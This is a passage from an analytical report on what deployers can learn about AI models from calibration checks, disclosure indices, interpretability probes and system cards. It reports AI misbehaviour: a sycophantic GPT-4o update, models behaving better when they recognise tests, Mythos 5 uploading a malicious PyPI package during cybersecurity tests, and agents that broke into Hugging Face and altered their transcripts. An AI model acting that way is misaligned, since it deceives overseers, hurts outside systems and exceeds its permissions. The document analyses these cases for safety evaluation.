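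Frontier developers don't seem to be moving steadily in this direction. Mythos 5.1 abstains less than the model before it, and Mythos 5.2 misjudges novelty. A deployer therefore has to look up or measure whether each release is well calibrated. A few hundred questions from the deployer's own work would be enough for a first impression, as long as they include some the model can't answer.

### Whether developers have become less open

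Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and customers' use. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The two averages don't show how much the typical company's disclosure changed, because the researchers revised many of the indicators and only nine companies appear in both years.

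| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| Average of the nine | 55 | 49 |

The average of these nine fell by 6 points, about a third of the overall drop. Most of the rest came about because five companies that averaged 63 left the index and four that averaged 22 joined. The new indicators, on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, could account for some of the 6 points, since a company can score lower on a harder test without disclosing any less.

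The falls at Meta and Mistral are too large to dismiss this way, and IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could do well on the new indicators. So the index is fair evidence that some developers disclose less, but weak evidence of a general collapse in disclosure. It also measures what companies disclose, not how well their models work, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models make fewer errors than Anthropic's.

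### An update that went wrong without a card

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

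*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward apparently weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

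A company using the updated model to advise employees on disputes with their managers, for example, needed to know that the model would now tend to side with the employee. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, but for the update it issued only short release notes about improvements. A new card probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI hadn't measured this tendency.

The company could have caught the problem without knowing the mechanism, by keeping fifty descriptions of disputes in which the employee was clearly wrong and counting how often the model agreed with the employee before and after the update. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch. Outsiders now measure sycophancy too. Gray Swan, for example, reports a rate of 17.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

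### What version pinning does for a deployer

A company that rents a model can often pin it, which means naming an exact version that the provider promises not to change. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, companies could use either a dated version of the model or a name that always pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. The update automatically reached everyone who used ChatGPT and the companies using that name, but not those that had pinned a dated version.

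Pinning a model's version keeps test results valid. If a hospital has measured a model's sensitivity on its own messages, the figure applies as long as the version stays the same. Without pinning, the provider can replace the model after the hospital has tested it but before the hospital starts using it with patients.

Deployers can pin a version only until the developer retires it. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, reports that Anthropic won't retire the model before 9 November 2027, a year after its launch. A hospital that takes six months to validate a model might get only six months of use before it has to prepare for the next one. Pinning also preserves the version's existing faults, and a deployer who stays on an old version may miss improvements, such as a fall in overstepping from 48 to 0 per cent.

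A model's version name may not cover everything that affects its output. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable are separate classifiers that block some harmless requests as a precaution, and the company says it is still working to reduce these false alarms. A biology laboratory could therefore find that its requests go through one month and not another, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the model has to write such instructions itself and can't rely on results from claude.ai.

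When a provider retires a pinned model version, the deployer has to repeat its tests on the successor, but it can reuse its labels because they don't depend on the model. Labelling is most of the work in local validation. A hospital that has already labelled 2,400 messages can run them through the new version and compare the two versions' outputs message by message before it switches.

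## An experiment on correcting triage errors from inside the model

A deployer that finds a model missing emergencies can rewrite the prompt, add a human check or choose another model. Interpretability research suggests another option, which is to change the model's activations while it runs. If the activations already contain the information that a message is dangerous, this might bring out the right answer. Basu and Patel, who also led the test of thirteen tools on Medicaid messages, tried this with colleagues in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). A probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the best intervention corrected only about a quarter of the dangerous cases the model had missed.

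### The cases and the two models

The researchers used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction, a child's overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians judged every case. Each model, instructed to act as a triage assistant, read a case and answered in its own words. An answer counted as catching the hazard if it contained any of 23 phrases, such as "call 911" or "same day".

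Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can read and overwrite the strength of each one. Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, is an ordinary language model. Both are small and free to download.

| Model | Hazards caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51 of 144 (35 per cent) | 78 of 256 (30 per cent) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 of 144 (45 per cent) | 40 of 256 (16 per cent) |

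Steerling flagged hazards barely more often than harmless cases. Qwen did better, but it caught only 3 of the 12 hazards in the real messages.

The researchers then trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers. They averaged the activations over all the words of a case, fitted a logistic regression to the physicians' labels, and tested it on cases not used in training. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982.

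### How the interventions worked

In Steerling, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard and overwrote their strengths. They tested five levels on the written cases, from fully off to fully on. Oddly, turning the concepts fully off worked best for correcting misses.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features whose activity differed between hazardous and harmless cases. They fixed the top 20 features at their average activity on the hazards Qwen had caught, and then at twice that level.

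The other two interventions push Qwen's activations from "missed" towards "caught". The researchers averaged the activations of the 65 hazards Qwen had caught and of the 79 it had missed, and took the difference as a direction. While Qwen processed the last word of the input, they replaced its activations h with

h + α × (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,

where m₁ is the average for caught hazards, m₀ is the average for missed ones, and α is the strength of the push. The paper calls this "activation patching" at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator vector steering" at layer 23. The formulas are identical, so the four methods are really three.

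| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
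| Qwen: random push at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The strongest push raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80, which is 56 per cent of the hazards and still far below the 80 per cent minimum from the Medicaid test. Basu and colleagues conclude that language models contain near-perfect knowledge of the task, but that current interpretability methods can't reliably turn it into correct answers.

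### The gap of 53 percentage points

The paper's headline "53-percentage-point gap" between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour is the probe's AUROC (98.2 per cent) minus Qwen's sensitivity (45.1 per cent). These are different quantities, since only sensitivity depends on a threshold. A probe with the same AUROC could also have a sensitivity of 45 per cent if its threshold were high enough.

Accuracy across all cases is a fairer comparison. In the paper, the probe classified 96 per cent of cases correctly and Qwen's answers 70 per cent, a gap of 26 points. But the 96 per cent is hard to interpret because the two halves of the data, the written cases and the real messages, are so different. A classifier that labelled every written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right in 320 of 400 cases, or 80 per cent, which is higher than Qwen's accuracy, without using any information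 about symptoms.

The AUROC of this crude classifier is the average number of points earned across all pairs of one hazard and one harmless case. A pair earns one point if the hazard has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and none otherwise.

| Hazard is | Harmless case is | Number of pairs | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Real | 132 × 188 = 24,816 | 1 |
| Written | Written | 132 × 68 = 8,976 | ½ |
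| Real | Real | 12 × 188 = 2,256 | ½ |
| Real | Written | 12 × 68 = 816 | 0 |

The points total 30,432 across 36,864 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A probe could easily pick up the difference between a physician's prose and a patient's text message. The test should therefore have measured the probe separately on each half, but the paper gives the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together.

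Still, the source of the cases can't explain the whole result. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked only about 660 pairs in the wrong order. If all of them were pairs of written cases, the AUROC among written cases would still be 0.93, so the probe must separate those quite well. The experiment gives a much looser bound on the AUROC among real messages, which is the figure a hospital would most want. If all the wrongly ordered pairs were pairs of real messages, that AUROC would be 0.71. At the lower end of the paper's confidence interval for the overall AUROC (0.968), it could be 0.48, which is no better than chance.

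### Whether the probe reads the model's knowledge

A high AUROC also doesn't show that Qwen has inferred anything from the message. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 0, where Qwen has done hardly any processing and an average over all the words is little more than a list of the words in the message. Later layers raised the AUROC by only 0.02.

The triage experiment did not compare its probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) made that comparison in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on five Qwen 2.5 models to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, a classifier that used only word counts from the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall. The triage probe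 might likewise be relying only on information about the input's words that is present in Qwen's activations.

There is better evidence that models represent urgency. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used 60 cases from a single source, so their probes couldn't exploit a difference between sources. On the text of the case, the probes recognised emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in three small models. At the point where the model chose its answer, the AUROC was still 0.87 or more in the smallest, but in Qwen3-8B it had fallen to about 0.5. If Qwen 2.5 behaves the same way, Basu and colleagues steered it at a position where little of this information was left. (Sixty cases is a small number, and these probes may have relied on vocabulary too.)

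Larger models also fail to act on what they have recognised, and this is visible from their outputs alone. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested them on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports that models recognise clinical evidence much better than they choose the next action. The gap between recognising and acting is therefore probably real, but readers shouldn't expect it to be 53 points wide.

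### Answers that the keywords misread

Qwen may have caught many of the hazards it was scored as missing. It often wrote that someone should "contact the patient's healthcare provider", because its instructions said a care coordinator was asking. The list contained "contact your provider" but not this wording. When the researchers used a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 per cent, or 105 of 144 hazards. Their method of subtraction then gives a gap of 25 points instead of 53.

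Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the results of the interventions, because they scored the answers the same way before and after. I'm not convinced, because the refined list removes 40 of the 79 misses that the interventions had to correct. A push that changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider" would have counted as a correction without making any patient safer. The direction of the push could even partly reflect this difference in wording, because the researchers computed it from answers sorted by the original list.

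Keyword matching also credits bad answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported chest tightness. The model attributed the symptoms to anxiety and added that the patient should "seek emergency care" if warning signs appeared. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the model had made the urgent advice conditional. The triage study would have counted the answer as a success because its keyword list contains "seek emergency". Another 21 of the written hazards were about privacy, and a sensible answer to those might contain none of the 23 phrases on the list.

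### How much the failed corrections prove

The sparse autoencoder was very unlikely to work. The researchers trained it to learn 16,384 features from 62,662 activations, one for each token in the 400 cases, which is fewer than four tokens per feature. The autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma models, each learned from at least 4 billion tokens. The triage study's autoencoder also had 1,455 active features per token on average, while those in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for newer Qwen models, use 50 or 100. With so many features active, fixing 20 of them might well have no effect.

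Even so, it is strange that no verdict changed. Basu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's later layers compensated for the change. A software fault would produce the same result, and such faults are easy to miss. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had to avoid a common way of loading models because it made their code for reading activations fail without an error message.

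The Steerling result is uninformative for a different reason. The model had very little stable performance for an intervention to improve. It had caught 36 per cent of the written hazards, and it chose its words with some randomness. If it had answered every case again, independently of its first answer, it would have "corrected" about 36 per cent of its misses and "spoiled" about 64 per cent of its detections. Switching off random concepts gave similar figures of 31 and 62 per cent.

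The best result, by contrast, may look better than it is. The researchers computed the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they report its effect only on hazards, not on the 256 harmless cases. Steering that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would be useless, but on the hazards alone it would correct every miss without spoiling any correct answer. They also tried a more cautious prompt only on Steerling, so we can't tell whether one would have helped Qwen more than steering did.

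Other studies also found that steering corrects few errors. Roy and colleagues steered seven models on trivia questions, at six strengths each, and corrected no wrong answers. That is less surprising than the triage result, because steering a model towards "true" can't supply an answer it never learned. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used well-trained autoencoders and changed at most 2 of 60 answers, though they targeted features of the question's format rather than of urgency. All of these experiments changed one layer at a time in small models. They don't rule out a better method, but no hospital should rely on steering to repair a triage tool today.

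### Using the probe as an alarm

A probe can be useful without correcting the model, which is the best reply to the paper. As Basu and colleagues suggest, it can flag cases for a clinician. A hospital could run the probe on every message and have a nurse read those with a high score, whatever the model had answered.

To set the threshold, the hospital needs its own labelled messages. In an invented example, it has labelled 2,400 messages and found 200 hazards, and a missed hazard is 25 times as bad as a needless review. The hospital can then try several thresholds and add up the harm at each one.

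| Threshold | Hazards caught, of 200 | Harmless messages flagged, of 2,200 | Harm: 25 × misses + needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 66 | 2,066 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 220 | 1,220 |
| 0.3 | 184 | 550 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 194 | 1,100 | 1,250 |

The hospital should choose 0.3. Clinicians would then read 734 messages, or 31 per cent of the total, and the probe would still miss 16 hazards. This procedure works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because it doesn't treat them as probabilities. But the hospital has picked the threshold that looked best on these messages, so it should check the result on other messages that include enough hazards. The 12 in the real messages of the triage study are far too few, because even a probe that caught all 12 could have a true sensitivity of 78 per cent.

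A threshold chosen on different data would be risky. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They tested four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, and had Claude rewrite each question and answer in the style of a patient, a clinician taking notes or a casual internet user. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.80 on the original textbook style. It fell by 0.13 on average in the other styles, and by 0.23 on questions from a different exam. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.34.

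Probes for other purposes can do even worse on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. They were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data.

The hospital therefore has to validate a probe on its own patients and the way they write. It would have to repeat the validation whenever it changed the model, since a probe fits one set of weights. It should also train an ordinary text classifier on the same labels. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the hospital can use it for the alarm and doesn't need the model's activations.

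### Probing, asking and sampling

The triage probe checks the patient's message for danger. Many deployers would rather have a warning that the model's answer is wrong, whatever the subject. They could get one from a probe, the model's stated confidence, or a comparison of its repeated answers.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for probes. The researchers had Claude search the web to check names, dates, citations and other details in thousands of long answers, and trained probes to flag invented details as a model writes them. Roy and colleagues compared probes with a simpler signal, the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer.

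| Test | Model | AUROC of probe | AUROC of alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details in long medical answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | Ten samples: 0.60 |
| Short trivia answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | Ten samples: 0.81 |
| Short trivia answers (Roy and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | Word probabilities: 0.75 |

The two trivia results differ partly because the researchers set up their tests differently. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers and kept only trivia questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. Roy and colleagues had 500 questions and kept them all. A deployer with a few hundred labelled cases is in a position more like that of Roy and colleagues.

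Asking a model whether its answer is correct works fairly well for short answers. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the probability Qwen gave to "yes" when asked this had an AUROC within 0.01 of the probe's. Both methods beat sampling, though the sampling method used only three extra samples. Asking works much less well for long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in the models' own answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia.

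The confidence a model expresses depends heavily on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 87 per cent of the replies were 90 or higher. When they offered a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for errors, the models passed on 27 per cent of those same questions. They also found that confidence stated in words, once converted to probabilities, had a lower calibration error than sampling or probes, because it stayed close to the average success rate. But it was the worst of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling ten answers worked best and the probe came second, although the probe was trained to predict disagreement between answers rather than errors.

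Sampling a model's answer several times can miss an error if the model repeats it. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) measured how often this happens in five models that describe medical images. In the worst of them, about a fifth of the hallucinations were consistent across samples. Detectors that used the models' internals beat the alternatives by 19.5 AUROC points on average. The activations gave information that repeated questions couldn't, which is the best reason for a deployer to want them.

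Probes also take little computation to run because they don't need the model to generate extra answers, and they can give a warning before it has written anything. But they still miss many errors. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of accurate details, the probe of Obeso and colleagues caught 65 per cent of the invented ones in the medical answers. A more elaborate version, which adds small trainable parts to the model, caught 71 per cent.

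They also used the elaborate version to stop Llama from answering when the score was high. On 100 difficult factual questions, right answers fell from about 21 to 10, but wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too great for practical use, but that depends on the deployer. A bank that loses as much from one wrong answer as it gains from several right ones should benefit from the trade.

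### Who can read the activations

A deployer can usually train a probe only on a model that it runs itself, because companies that rent one get text and at most word probabilities, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) explains. The provider could run a probe for them and return its score with each answer, but it would still need the deployer's labelled cases to set a threshold. (Laboratories can also study their own models' activations before release.)

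A hospital that rents its triage model can get around this by downloading a second, open-weight model, feeding it the patients' messages and training the probe on that model. This can also work for checking answers. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model usually detected another model's hallucinations nearly as well as its own, with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. But probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the information needed to detect a large model's mistakes. The largest model in that comparison had 24 or 70 billion parameters, depending on the test, so the results don't show whether the method works on answers from current frontier models.

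## Interpretability in the laboratories' own checks before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read every activation of the models they sell and employ researchers to do so, while their customers mostly lack this access. If interpretability improves decisions about frontier models, the first signs should appear in these companies' pre-release checks and in the systems they use to monitor deployed models.

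### How an attribution graph is built

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, arrived at particular answers. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to one another and finally to an answer. A companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which has five steps.

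1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. For Haiku it had 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a meaning that people can recognise.
2. For one prompt, they substitute these features for the neurons. They copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add an error term wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's.
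3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and drop those that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Without this test, the researchers would have explained only the substitute network, an imperfect copy of Haiku.

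Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The graphs are also poor at explaining why something did not happen. In one test, Haiku began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, and the graph didn't show why it hadn't refused sooner. A hospital would have the same problem if it wanted to know why a model failed to react to an emergency.

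### What the graphs revealed about errors

One success concerns invented facts. Haiku has a group of features that make it reply that it can't answer, and they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names and subjects suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for Jordan suppress the refusal features and the model answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress them, so the model replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, seemingly at random.

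The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. But their interventions often had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't stop Haiku from answering about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

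A deployer can act on this finding without seeing a graph, because it describes a failure and its likely cause. For example, a law firm could test a model on obscure rulings by famous judges, since the model may be more likely to invent answers about these than about rulings by unfamiliar judges. The firm would still have to measure how often this happens, because the evidence comes from a few prompts on a model released in October 2024.

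A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also differ from the method it used. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from such texts, separately from the skill of adding.

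In a harder case, a user asked for a cosine that Haiku couldn't calculate and said they had worked out an answer by hand. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, although its written steps looked like an independent calculation.

Both results are useful to anyone who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning. If an employer asks a chatbot why it gave an applicant a score of 35, the reply may have little to do with how the model produced the score. An accountant who wants a model to check a total should leave the expected total out of the prompt. The accountant could also test whether the expected total affects the answer by asking with and without it, which takes a minute and requires no access to the model's internals.

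The medical examples are closer to what a hospital would want. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In another example, about a man with signs of heart failure, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing diagnoses. They warn that such examples don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

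Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets others build the graphs for popular open-weight models. A hospital that runs its own model could use it to investigate a few strange answers. It would be a poor tool for routine checks, because people do much of the interpretation by hand and the method often yields nothing.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

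In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were interested in prompts unlike those used for training, because a monitor has to handle requests that nobody anticipated. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which also need little compute. One might have expected the autoencoders to do well, because their features have a readable meaning, while a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

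Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding accidental correlations and faulty data, but simpler methods gave similar results. The triage experiment also fits this pattern, since a probe did well and fixing autoencoder features corrected nothing, though its autoencoder was weak.

All this evidence concerns detecting a property that someone has already named and labelled. A probe can't be trained to find a problem nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder's list of features might point to one. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses for autoencoders. But a deployer who wants an alarm for a known failure should start with a probe.

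By December 2025, according to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the DeepMind researchers thought that most interpretability methods coped badly with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models that act as agents and reason at length. Meanwhile, probes had become good enough to use in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research done with a Google group that added probes to Gemini models in production.

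### Why test awareness weakens behavioural evidence

A laboratory's tests can predict how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and m₀ its rate in the others. The laboratory measures

m = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀.

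A deployer needs to know m₀, the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not think it is being tested, because in real use there is normally no test to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory sees misbehaviour in 1 per cent of test cases, but the model recognises 80 per cent of the cases as tests and never misbehaves in those. All the misbehaviour then falls in the other 20 per cent, so m₀ is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about m₀.

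Whether a model recognises a test matters mostly for conduct such as cheating, deception or exceeding permissions. A model that misreads a contract clause will probably misread it either way. Deployers also have an advantage over laboratories, because they can build realistic tests from their own past cases.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic reported that the model recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Researchers could count how often the model wrote that it suspected a test, but this count could miss tests it recognised without saying so.

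They therefore looked at the model's internals, as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes. They probed for internal signs of test awareness and studied how the model's representations had changed during training. They also suppressed the signs of test awareness and repeated two kinds of test: honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, and longer conversations with an automated auditor.

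Suppression is an attempt to measure m₀ directly. If the model misbehaves more once the representations are suppressed, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. But suppression can also disturb other computations, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Suppressing random representations of the same strength is therefore a useful comparison, as the triage experiment showed.

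Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results. Some of the improvement came in situations that could easily occur in real use, where the model had no way to tell that it was being tested. He still thought awareness had some effect in many places. His main conclusion is reassuring for deployers, but it doesn't give them a rate of misbehaviour corrected for test awareness.

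Anthropic has treated models' recognition of tests differently in its later system cards. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognised tests without saying so. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

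The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 contains a figure based on internal readouts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for test awareness |
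|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 36 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 32 per cent |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair. A reader can't tell from 43 per cent whether the model behaved better, worse or just differently in those transcripts.

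If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in the 43 per cent of transcripts, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the formula would put the rate in the remaining 57 per cent at 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75, times the overall rate. That would be a modest correction for most deployers. It could be much larger if the readouts missed many cases, or if the model was most likely to recognise the scenarios in which it would otherwise have behaved worst.

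The system card could report the result of a suppression test in a single line, giving both the measured rate of misbehaviour and the rate after suppression. A bank that lets agents handle payments could use the second figure.

### Internal measurements after real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

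Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation. In September it withdrew this judgement and admitted that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements. The investigators had meanwhile used several other methods.

| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Show the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79 per cent of it real; in the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real after only 1 per cent of its actions |
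| Add signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload, and rerun it | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns instead of 11, but went ahead about as often |
| Tell it outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Measure how closely activations resemble those that precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6 per cent of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, and 8.2 per cent in a comparison |
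| Translate activations into sentences with another network | 44 of 234 actions that mentioned a simulation carried a signal that the surroundings were real |

The last two rows are the interpretability results. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. This seems right, because the difference between 11.6 and 8.2 per cent is small, and the network that turns activations into sentences can produce false descriptions. The figure of 44 in 234 is hard to interpret without knowing that network's false alarm rate.

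The same tool was used on a research model that had also attacked outsiders. When copies of this model were asked whether they would continue if the target were certainly real, they answered no in 225 of 300 replies, but continued with the task in 210 of those 225. The tool found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 replies, and none in replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the other 15 replies, the difference could easily be due to chance, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a set of 15 replies would contain no such signs about half the time.

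Most of the useful evidence came from the behavioural experiments. They showed that the model judged evidence very differently in context and out of context, and identified what would have stopped the model. Anthropic has since added tests that imitate the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it could have designed these from the transcripts alone. Its earlier pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

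Investigators of another incident had even less evidence. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry reports that the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and some agents had altered parts of their transcripts. Internal measurements might have been particularly useful here, though nobody can say what they would have added.

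AISI investigated a separate attack that Mythos 5 carried out during AISI's own tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This rule is sensible for deployers too, and they can apply it without deciding what the model believed.

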